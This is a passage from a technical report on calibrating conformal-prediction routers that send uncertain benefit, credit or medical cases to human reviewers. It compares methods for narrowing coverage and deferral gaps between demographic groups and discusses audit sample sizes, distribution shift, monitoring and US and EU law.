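Vadlamani, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *A Generic Framework for Conformal Fairness*, keep one threshold for all groups but raise it as needed to narrow the coverage gaps between them. They start at the pooled threshold and try higher values, up to the highest score in the calibration set. For each value, they estimate every group's coverage, allowing for the number of cases in the group. They then use the lowest threshold at which the largest gap is within a chosen tolerance.

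This search requires group membership in the calibration data but not at decision time, which makes it useful where the law forbids using the attribute in a decision. It can also target other gaps, such as group differences in how often eligible people's prediction sets include the label "eligible". It can choose a separate threshold for each label, so that one difficult label doesn't enlarge everyone's sets.

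In the benefits office, raising the shared threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 brings coverage to 96% for younger claimants and 90% for older ones. Both groups meet the target, and the deferral gap is 15 points, compared with 35 under separate thresholds. But caseworkers review 650 of every 2,000 claims instead of 410, and the coverage gap only shrinks from 7 points to 6. A threshold high enough to put both labels in every set would close both gaps, but caseworkers would then review every claim. Vadlamani and colleagues judge the results by coverage-type gaps and set size, not by deferral rates.

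### Shrinkage between pooled and separate thresholds

Tasar also tested *shrinkage*, which sets each group's threshold between the pooled one and its own:

group's threshold = (1 − γ) × pooled threshold + γ × group's own threshold

Setting γ to 0 gives pooled calibration, and setting it to 1 gives group-wise calibration. Tasar tried 21 values from 0 to 1. As γ increased, the deferral gap rose steadily on average, while the coverage gap moved steadily towards its value under group-wise calibration. No value in between minimized both gaps.

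For offices that care about both gaps, Tasar recommends a γ between 0.25 and 0.5 as a rule of thumb, and also suggests choosing γ by minimizing a weighted sum of the gaps. These suggestions fit together poorly if both gaps change linearly with γ, because the weighted sum is then linear too, and its minimum is at 0 or 1 unless the sum is constant. On the Adult dataset, group-wise calibration cut the coverage gap by 3.8 points and widened the deferral gap by 7.8. If those changes were linear in γ, pooled calibration would minimize the sum when coverage had less than about two thirds of the weight, and group-wise calibration would minimize it when coverage had more.

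Shrinkage makes more sense when an office has a limit on the deferral gap. If it could accept a gap of up to 8 points on Adult, a γ of about 0.37 would narrow the coverage gap as far as that limit allows. On COMPAS, German Credit and Taiwan Credit, separate thresholds widened both gaps, so moving towards them had no benefit.

Intermediate values of γ have no formal coverage guarantee. In Tasar's tests, overall coverage stayed within 0.3 percentage points of 90% at every value. An office that wants a guarantee could calculate the differences between the groups' thresholds on one set of cases, subtract them from the groups' scores, and run pooled calibration on a fresh set. This restores the guarantee for overall coverage, but not for coverage within each group.

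The table compares the policies for the benefits office. Each pair of figures is for claimants under 40 and those 40 and over. Final accuracy assumes that caseworkers decide 80% of deferred claims correctly.

| Policy | Thresholds | Coverage | Deferral rate | Reviews per 2,000 claims | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.70 / 0.70 | 93.5% / 86.5% | 15% / 26% | 410 | 90.5% / 81.3% |
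| Separate | 0.60 / 0.80 | 90% / 90% | 5% / 40% | 450 | 89.0% / 82.0% |
| Shrinkage, γ = 0.5 | 0.65 / 0.75 | 91.8% / 88.3% | 10% / 33% | 430 | 89.8% / 81.7% |
| Equal deferral | 0.77 / 0.67 | 95.1% / 84.9% | 21.5% / 21.5% | 430 | 90.8% / 80.6% |
| Higher shared threshold | 0.80 / 0.80 | 96% / 90% | 25% / 40% | 650 | 91.0% / 82.0% |

Equal deferral produces the largest accuracy gap, and separate thresholds produce the smallest. If the office can handle 200 more reviews, the higher shared threshold gives the older group the same accuracy as separate thresholds do, and it gives the younger group higher accuracy than any other policy.

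Separate thresholds, shrinkage and equal deferral all require knowing the claimant's group at decision time. Where the group is unknown, Tasar mentions inferring it from proxies, such as by estimating race from surname and address, but warns that this carries its own risk of discrimination. Wrong guesses would also give some people another group's threshold.

### Gaps inside a group

Equal coverage for women and men can hide large differences within occupations. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this with *Tilted Mondrian*, which they introduced in October 2026, after their work on the conflict between equal coverage and equal set size. It adjusts the scores before group-wise calibration:

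1. On a separate set of cases, calculate group-wise thresholds and measure coverage for each combination of group and subcategory, such as female surgeons.
2. Within each subcategory, try raising the scores of the better-covered group and lowering those of the worse-covered one.
3. Keep only adjustments that preserve each group's overall coverage, widen no gap, take no coverage from the worse-covered side, and cost the better-covered side at most 1 percentage point.
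4. Choose the adjustment with the smallest remaining worst gap, then run ordinary group-wise calibration on fresh cases.

Each group keeps its 90% guarantee because the adjustment is fixed before the final calibration. The method requires the person's group and subcategory at decision time. If the subcategory is the label itself, it isn't required, and the adjustment applies to each candidate label.

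The worst coverage gap within an occupation fell from 16.1 to 9.0 points in Bias in Bios, with almost no change in average set size. In two tasks based on US census data, the worst gap within an education level fell from 3.7 to 1.4 points in one and from 3.3 to 2.4 in the other. On a time-use survey, the gap rose from only 1.0 point to 1.3.

Gao and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can achieve under these constraints. If a group's overall coverage is fixed, gains in one occupation must come from losses in others, so small occupations are easier to help than large ones. Suppose women have lower coverage than men among surgeons, who make up 2% of women's biographies, and higher coverage in occupations that make up 40%. If women's coverage in each of those occupations falls by 1 percentage point, coverage for female surgeons can rise by up to 20 points. Coverage for male surgeons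 can fall by 1 point, so the gap among surgeons can shrink by at most 21 points. If surgeons made up 20% of women's biographies, it could shrink by at most 3 points.

A second version targets differences in set size within subcategories. It cut the largest difference from 0.180 to 0.142 labels and from 0.188 to 0.146 in the census tasks, but by only 0.002 labels in the other two tasks. The researchers tested both versions on coverage and set size, but not on deferral. When there are only two labels and no set is empty, the set-size version would also target deferral gaps within subcategories.

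An overall gap can also mislead, because groups may differ in their mix of cases. In a task that predicts occupation from census data, Gao and colleagues compared the overall gap in set size between women and men with the gap within each education level, at many coverage targets. In each of five years, the two gaps had opposite signs by a substantial margin in 69 to 94 comparisons. After they reweighted the data to give women and men similar profiles, at most one such conflict remained per year. The reweighting changes how the gap is measured but leaves the prediction sets unchanged.

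### Groups nobody has listed

Sometimes the people with poor coverage don't share a single attribute. In *Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to find low-coverage subgroups of at least a minimum size in the calibration data. They draw several such subgroups from the network's output and compute a prediction set from each one. The final set includes every label that appears in any of these sets or in the pooled one.

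The method can only add labels to the set, so apart from cases with empty sets, the deferral rate can't fall. Under the published formula, every new case gets the combined set, whether or not it belongs to the subgroup. If the same score is used throughout, this is equivalent to using the highest threshold for everybody. The method should then have the same main drawback as a higher shared threshold, which is more review for people who were already well covered.

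In an artificial diagnosis task, the difficult cases were red females and blue males, where colour was an invented attribute, so neither sex nor colour alone identified them. The method kept coverage for this subgroup at 90% or more at every sample size and produced smaller sets than the only other method that reached 90%. It also did best on nursery school applications after the researchers added errors to one subgroup's labels. The researchers measured coverage, set size and running time, but not deferral.

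In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (October 2026) rescale the scores instead of combining sets. Their method learns a handful of typical score distributions and estimates how closely each case matches each one. It then converts each raw score into a percentile among similar cases. A score of 0.6 might be at the 95th percentile for one kind of case and the 70th for another. Finally, the method applies the same threshold to all the percentiles.

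The method guarantees only overall coverage. Coverage would be equal across groups if the percentiles were exactly right, but they are estimates. The model doesn't use sensitive attributes as inputs, so the office doesn't need to know anyone's group at decision time.

The table gives the average distance of the groups' coverage from 90%, in percentage points, followed by the average set size.

| Method | Artificial diagnoses | Nursery applications | Hospital records | Breast tissue images |
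|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 14.5 / 2.31 | 20.4 / 2.17 | 27.1 / 1.23 | 15.7 / 2.89 |
| Label-clustered | 4.9 / 2.43 | 12.8 / 1.12 | 3.5 / 1.30 | 10.7 / 3.26 |
| Learned groups | 4.7 / 2.58 | 13.3 / 1.23 | 0.5 / 1.17 | 7.4 / 2.96 |
| Stochastic grouping | 4.2 / 2.23 | 11.8 / 1.09 | 0.8 / 1.11 | 6.2 / 2.22 |

Stochastic grouping reduced both figures on every dataset compared with pooled calibration, but the pooled results look suspiciously poor. On the nursery applications, pooled calibration covered only 84% of cases overall, averaged over 20 runs, although the guarantee implies about 90%. On the hospital records, its overall coverage had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points between runs. The comparison with the other methods is more informative, and the gains in coverage over them are mostly small. The groups in the tissue images are diagnoses, not demographic groups. Zhong and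 colleagues didn't test deferral either.

### Why a better model can shrink both gaps

Each threshold gives a group one combination of coverage and deferral. With the current model, older claimants can have 82% coverage with 13% deferral, 86.5% with 26%, or 90% with 40%, while younger claimants can have 93.5% coverage with only 15% deferral. Recalibration can only choose among these combinations, so it often narrows one gap while widening the other.

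A better model changes the combinations. Suppose the office adds missing employment records and retrains the model, which improves its predictions for older claimants. Per 1,000 older claimants, the results are now:

| Probability of the best guess | Claims, before | Wrong guesses, before | Claims, after | Wrong guesses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | 600 | 100 | 700 | 60 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 140 | 35 | 120 | 30 |
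| 0.60–0.70 | 130 | 45 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.50–0.60 | 130 | 58 | 80 | 36 |

If nothing changes for younger claimants, the shared threshold for 90% overall coverage falls to about 0.64. The coverage gap shrinks from 7 points to 2.5, and the deferral gap from 11 points to 3. Caseworkers review about 200 of every 2,000 claims instead of 410. Coverage improves mostly because the model makes fewer confident mistakes about older claimants. A threshold can remove such mistakes only by also deferring many correct guesses.

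A better score can have a similar effect without retraining if it separates right guesses from wrong ones more reliably for the weaker group. Tasar's confidence-weighted score may be an example, since it had smaller average gaps than a shared threshold on both measures. An office that rents a language model can still supply missing documents or train a small add-on that predicts when the model is wrong.

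No score can remove ambiguity in the claims themselves, so it will remain appropriate to send some cases to a human reviewer. The office also has to recalibrate on fresh labelled cases after any change to the model, the information it receives, or the score.

### Matching the method to the goal

Several of these methods have never been tested in a router, so an office should treat the table as a list of candidates to compare on its own cases.

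| Goal | Method to try | Group needed at decision time? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage for known groups | Group-wise thresholds; Tasar advises at least 50 calibration cases per group | Yes | Usually a wider deferral gap |
| At least the target coverage for every known group | A higher shared threshold | No | More reviews for everybody |
| The same, with fewer reviews | The hybrid policy from the cardiovascular audit | Yes | Unequal deferral and coverage |
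| Equal deferral rates | Thresholds set by each group's confidence percentiles | Yes | Usually a wider coverage gap |
| A narrower coverage gap within a limit on the deferral gap | Shrinkage | Yes | No coverage guarantee without a further calibration step |
| More equal help for reviewers who see the sets | Label-clustered thresholds, compared with pooled ones | No | Possibly fewer singletons |
| Sets of about the same size for every case | Backward calibration | No | Less helpful sets, and no use as a switch |
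| Smaller coverage gaps within each group | Tilted Mondrian | Yes, and often the subcategory | Slightly lower coverage for people who were better covered |
| Better coverage for subgroups nobody has listed | Learned groups or stochastic grouping | No | Larger sets with learned groups; only an overall guarantee with stochastic grouping |
| A low automated error rate in each group | A confidence cutoff chosen for that error rate in each group | Yes | Possibly very little automation for some groups |
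| Smaller coverage and deferral gaps together | Better information, a better score or a retrained model | Not necessarily | Time, labelled data and recalibration |

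## How to check a router before release and while it runs

An office with a shortlist of calibration methods still has to find out how each one behaves on its own cases. The order of that work matters, because an auditor who chooses the groups or the goal after seeing the results can make almost any router look fair. A workable order is:

1. Write down which groups to compare, which gap matters most, how large it may be and how many reviews the office can afford.
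2. Split the labelled cases into separate parts for training the model, setting thresholds and testing.
3. Set the thresholds under each method on the shortlist.
4. Measure the results for every group on cases that played no part in the earlier steps.
5. Run a pilot with the people or the model that will take the deferred cases.
6. After release, keep checking a labelled sample from each group against limits agreed in advance.

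### Splitting the cases

Tasar uses 60% of the cases for training, 10% for correcting the model's probabilities, 10% for setting thresholds and 20% for testing. The parts have to stay separate because an office can't detect a bad threshold using the same cases that set it. If the office sets its threshold at the 451st of 500 scores, it covers 451 of those 500 cases, or 90.2%, however badly it does on new ones. Separate thresholds for each group would likewise show almost no coverage gap on the cases used to set them.

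All claims from one person belong in the same part of the data. The test cases should be the most recent, since the router will work on later claims than those it was trained on. An office that uses the test cases to pick the best of many methods also needs a fresh set for the final check, because the chosen method's result is partly luck.

Angelopoulos and Bates describe a way to find coding mistakes that takes little computation. The office saves all the scores, shuffles them at random into a calibration part and a test part, records the coverage, and repeats this many times. Shuffling makes the exchangeability assumption true, so the average coverage should be very close to 90%, and a clear shortfall points to a bug. Because of the shuffling, this check can't show whether last year's claims resemble next year's.

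### How many calibration cases each group needs

The coverage that an office ends up with depends partly on which cases happened to be in its calibration set. If no scores are tied, it varies across possible calibration sets according to a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1:

coverage ~ Beta(n + 1 − l, l), where l is (n + 1) × α, rounded down

A theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) implies that the standard deviation at a 90% target is about √(0.09 / (n + 2)). The last column below follows from the same distribution.

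| Calibration cases in the group | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance that true coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 100 | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 200 | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | close to zero |

Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keeps coverage between 88% and 92%. If each group is calibrated separately, each needs about 1,000 cases, far more than the minimum of 50 that Tasar advises. With five groups of 50 cases each, there is about a 45% chance that at least one group has true coverage below 85%.

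Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, argue that people with little data need a guarantee about the one predictor they have, not just the average. An office can get this guarantee by using the Beta distribution to choose a slightly higher score as its threshold. With 500 cases, using the 462nd score instead of the 451st makes it 95% certain that coverage is at least 90%. This amounts to aiming for about 92% coverage, whereas the cautious correction from Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues required 95.5%.

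With 50 cases, the office would take the 49th score instead of the 46th. With fewer than 29, even the highest score can't give 95% certainty. The extra safety requires more reviews, mostly for small groups, because their thresholds have to rise furthest.

### How precisely a test can measure a gap

For two groups with deferral rates p₁ and p₂, measured on m₁ and m₂ test cases:

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/m₂)

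If the router defers 30% of cases from one group and 20% from the other, with 500 test cases per group, the 10-point gap has a standard error of 2.7 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points. With 50 cases per group, the interval runs from −7 to 27 points, so the office can't tell which group the router defers more often. Measuring this gap to within 2 points takes about 3,550 cases per group.

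An office can calculate deferral rates from all its recent claims, because they don't require true labels. The automated error rate is harder to measure because it requires labels and leaves out the deferred cases. If the router defers 40% of 500 older claimants and 17% of the remaining 300 are decided wrongly, the margin of error on that rate is about 4 percentage points either way.

#### Intersecting groups

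An audit by sex and an audit by age can both miss a problem that affects older women. Tasar found larger deferral gaps between groups defined by two attributes, and concludes that auditing one attribute at a time systematically underestimates harm to people who are disadvantaged in several ways.

Dividing people more finely also leaves fewer cases in each group. Two sexes, three age bands and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations. Suppose an office has 1,200 test claims and the router's true deferral rate is 20% for every group. If the claims are split into two groups of 600, the measured rates will typically differ by about 2 percentage points. If they are split into 24 groups of 50, the highest and lowest rates will typically differ by about 22 points. Chance alone can therefore widen gaps by far more than the 10–29% that Tasar reports.

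An office can check how large a gap chance would produce by shuffling the group labels among its claims a thousand times and recording the largest gap each time. If the largest real gap exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. If it doesn't, the router may still treat the groups differently, so the office should report the interval and collect more cases.

For small groups, Tasar suggests smoothing the estimated threshold or using *cross-conformal* methods, which reuse training cases for calibration. Both make the threshold steadier but lose the exact coverage guarantee.

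### Ordinary design decisions can change who waits

Much of a router's behaviour depends on choices that developers make before calibration, often without thinking of them as fairness decisions. *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* (Broden, Simson and Kern, 2026) measured the effect of such choices using German social security records. The models predicted whether people who had just become unemployed would stay unemployed for more than a year. The researchers trained them on up to 25,000 cases from 2010 to 2014, calibrated them on 86,692 cases from 2015 and tested them on 89,710 cases from 2016.

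The study built 900 versions of the model, one for each combination of five model types, three training set sizes, three training periods, two ways of handling the scale of the variables, five rules for leaving out sex, nationality or age, and training data with or without non-Germans. Every version used a shared threshold and a 90% target.

The average set size ranged from 1.11 to 1.33 labels. A router with the singleton rule would therefore have deferred from 11% to 33% of job seekers, depending on the version. Model type explained 31% of this variation, scaling 19%, training size 18%, and the combination of model type and scaling another 17%. Whether sex, nationality or age was left out explained less than 1%.

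| Group | Median coverage across the 900 versions |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.2% |
| Women | 91.0% |
| Non-Germans | 91.1% |
| Non-German men | 92.7% |
| Non-German women | 88.6% |

An audit by sex or by nationality alone would have found nothing wrong with the typical version. Coverage also varied much more between versions for non-Germans than it did overall. Some of that variation may come from the 450 versions trained on data with no non-Germans.

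Tree-based models, such as random forests, gave smaller prediction sets than linear models but lower coverage for non-German women. A developer who picked the model with the fewest deferrals could therefore have chosen one of the worst for that group.

Broden and colleagues advise comparing many versions in this way before choosing one. They would favour versions with equal set sizes if people will handle many of the cases, and versions with equal coverage if the model will handle most of them. The advice on equal coverage fits the arithmetic of the singleton rule. If two groups have 90% coverage and deferral rates of 5% and 10%, their automated error rates are 10.5% and 11.1%, so equal coverage nearly equalizes the errors. The advice on equal set sizes rests on the trials by Cresswell and colleagues, which didn't test a router.

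### A pilot with the real second decider

A test on old cases can measure coverage and deferral, but not how well reviewers will do. An office can begin by running the router silently while caseworkers still decide every claim. This shows whose claims the router would defer and how accurate caseworkers are without it, both on those claims and on the ones the model would handle. The office needs both accuracy figures for each group to calculate improvement.

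The office can then let the router handle a limited share of real claims. Reviewers should face the mix of cases, workload and screens they will have after release, since Pesenti and colleagues found that the mix alone can change accuracy. An experienced caseworker should decide a random sample again without seeing the earlier decision, so that the office isn't measuring reviewers against their own answers. The pilot should also record how long each group waits. If the second decider is a language model, the pilot should use its final version and prompt.

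The group with the fewest deferrals determines how long the pilot must last. To measure a reviewer accuracy of about 80% to within 5 points, the office needs about 250 deferred claims from each group. If the router defers 40% of claims from older people and 5% of claims from younger people, the office will need 625 claims from older people and 5,000 from younger people to get that many deferrals in each group.

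### When the cases change

A router that passes every test can still fail later because the claims change. The simplest change is a shift in the mix of groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) explains that coverage falls if more cases come from a group with high scores and rises if more come from a group with low scores.

In the benefits office, if older people's share of claims rises from half to 80%, overall coverage under the shared threshold falls from 90% to 87.9%, even though coverage stays at 93.5% for younger claimants and 86.5% for older ones. Separate thresholds would still give each group 90% coverage.

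Angelopoulos and Bates describe a correction that gives more weight to the types of calibration cases that have become more common. Here, each older claimant's score would count 1.6 times and each younger claimant's 0.4 times, which would raise the shared threshold to about 0.76. The correction assumes that similar claims still have the same chance of being eligible. If the eligibility rules change, the office needs new labelled cases.

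#### A lower review rate that hid missed deaths

The share of people with a given outcome can also change. A common response is to adjust the model's predicted risks to the new rate. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this approach in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*. They applied two models, trained on one set of lung cancer patients to predict death within two years, to 123 patients from another set, 28 of whom had died.

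If the prediction set contained only "survives", the system released the patient without review. Everyone else went to a clinician, including patients whose set contained only "dies". The researchers used 31 patients to adjust the risks, another 31 to set thresholds and the remaining 61 to test. They averaged the results over 200 random splits.

| Thresholds | Model using clinical data: patients reviewed / deaths released | Model using scans: patients reviewed / deaths released |
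|---|---|---|
| Shared, risks not adjusted | 100% / 0% | 47.8% / 41.1% |
| Shared, risks adjusted | 42.5% / 39.0% | 47.8% / 41.0% |
| Separate for each outcome | 95.6% / 1.7% | 98.0% / 1.9% |

"Deaths released" is the share of deaths that occurred among patients the system had released without review. For the model using clinical data, the adjustment cut reviews by more than half, and overall coverage fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, but the system now released 39% of the patients who went on to die.

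Overall coverage missed this because most of the calibration patients survived, and their scores largely determined the threshold. If a share π of people have an outcome, overall coverage of 1 − α guarantees only this much coverage among them:

coverage among people with the outcome ≥ 1 − α/π

With 22.8% deaths and α = 0.1, the lower limit is 56%. If only 10% of a group's claimants were eligible, the limit would be zero, so a router could reach 90% coverage for that group and still wrongly reject every eligible person in it. This is another reason to check eligible people separately within each group.

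Separate thresholds for each outcome avoided most of the missed deaths, but only by sending nearly everyone to review. In 77% of splits, the calibration set contained fewer than the nine deaths that a 90% target requires, so the system had to send every patient to review. Li and colleagues attribute the high review rate to this shortage, but the rate was still 85% with 61 calibration patients, when the shortage almost never occurred. A threshold based on about 14 deaths is still very cautious, but the model probably also separates the two outcomes poorly.

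The study reshuffled a single small set of patients and didn't compare demographic groups, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. The shortage of cases would be worse in an audit by group, because each combination of group and outcome needs its own labelled cases.

### Watching a live router

Even without true labels, an office can watch for problems by tracking each group's deferral rate, share of empty prediction sets, distribution of model confidence and waiting time for review. A sudden change in any of these is worth investigating, but coverage can also fall without one. For example, if the eligibility rules change but the model doesn't, the router will keep making the same decisions with the same confidence, and more of them will be wrong.

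General tests for changed data don't solve this problem. For models used during the COVID-19 pandemic, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports coverage of 84% to nearly 100% on validation data but 12% to 100% on later data. Two standard tests detected a change in every task but couldn't distinguish the tasks where coverage fell sharply from those where the change was harmless.

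Overall coverage can also mislead after the inputs change. In 2026, Sharma and Dutta tested image models on sketches instead of photographs. Overall coverage was still about 86%, but coverage for the worst category was close to zero. Setting a separate threshold for each category on the original images didn't prevent this.

The office needs fresh labels, including for automated decisions, which nobody would otherwise check. Appeals are a poor substitute, because many people don't appeal and nobody appeals against a wrong approval. A better source is a monthly random sample of automated decisions from each group, which caseworkers decide again without seeing the model's answer.

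MAPIE, a software library for conformal prediction, includes a monitor that raises an alarm only when the lower confidence limit for the error rate rises above a chosen maximum. Suppose caseworkers find 30 mistakes in 150 automated decisions. The error rate is 20%, and a simple 95% lower limit is about 15%. An office with a maximum of 12% should act, while one with a maximum of 18% should check more cases before acting.

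Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Ten groups checked every month make 120 checks a year, and if every group's error rate were exactly at the maximum, about six checks would raise an alarm by chance. The office should allow for this when it sets its limits and decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm, such as by sending all of a group's claims to caseworkers until it has recalibrated and tested again.

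### Missing group data and proxies

All of these checks require knowing which demographic groups people belong to, and many offices don't have that information. People who decline to state their ethnicity may differ from those who answer, so an audit should report them as a separate category.

Guessing people's group from their surname and address can make a gap in deferral rates look smaller than it is. Suppose a minority makes up 10% of claimants, the router defers 40% of them and 20% of everyone else, and the guess is wrong for 10% of people in each group. Half of the people guessed to be in the minority don't belong to it, because the majority is so much larger. The measured gap is then about 10 points instead of 20. If wrong guesses are related to deferral, the measured gap can also be too large. Asking a random sample of claimants for their actual group would show how accurate the guesses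 are.

### Testing with group data and deciding with it

The law often treats using group data to test a router differently from using it to set separate thresholds. In a test, the office looks at group membership afterwards, and nobody's decision depends on their own group. With separate thresholds, the office uses group membership to decide who handles each case. The higher shared threshold of Vadlamani and colleagues falls in between, since it uses group data only for calibration.

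#### United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex and other traits in any aspect of a credit transaction. That probably includes deciding who has to wait for a review, so setting separate thresholds by race or sex would be legally risky even if the lender meant to help.

The regulation under this Act also used to recognize *disparate impact*, under which a neutral rule could be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed disparate impact from the regulation in April 2026, effective 21 July. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) states that the Act does not authorize such claims. A lawsuit in federal court in Washington seeks to overturn the change, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking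 Finalized* points out that the Fair Housing Act and many state laws still impose liability for unequal effects, so lenders still have legal reasons to test for them.

The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act since 1971. A 2025 executive order calls for eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible, but an executive order can't repeal a statute. Title VII also forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It is less clear whether this covers a threshold that only determines who gets a human review, but an employer that used separate thresholds for different groups would be taking a serious risk.

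#### European Union

EU data protection law, the GDPR, gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion and health, among other things, but not to data on age or sex. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, widened the permission to use this specially protected data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission used to cover only providers of high-risk AI systems. It now also covers organizations that use those systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models.

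The use must be exceptional and strictly necessary. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists further conditions. Other data, such as synthetic data, must be insufficient, and the office must limit re-use, keep the data secure and delete it once it has corrected the bias. An audit of a sample can meet these conditions. A router that looked up every new claimant's ethnicity to choose a threshold would have trouble meeting them, although the word "correction" could arguably cover this use.

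Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a purely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorized by law. Many singleton decisions on benefits or loans would fall under it, so sending the uncertain cases to a reviewer doesn't settle whether the office may automate the rest. The article also restricts the use of specially protected data in such decisions, which is another obstacle to setting thresholds by ethnicity.

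Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, including by overriding or stopping it. This requirement applies to the whole system, so an office can't meet it just by having caseworkers review the deferred cases. The requirement isn't in force yet. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include those used in hiring and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.
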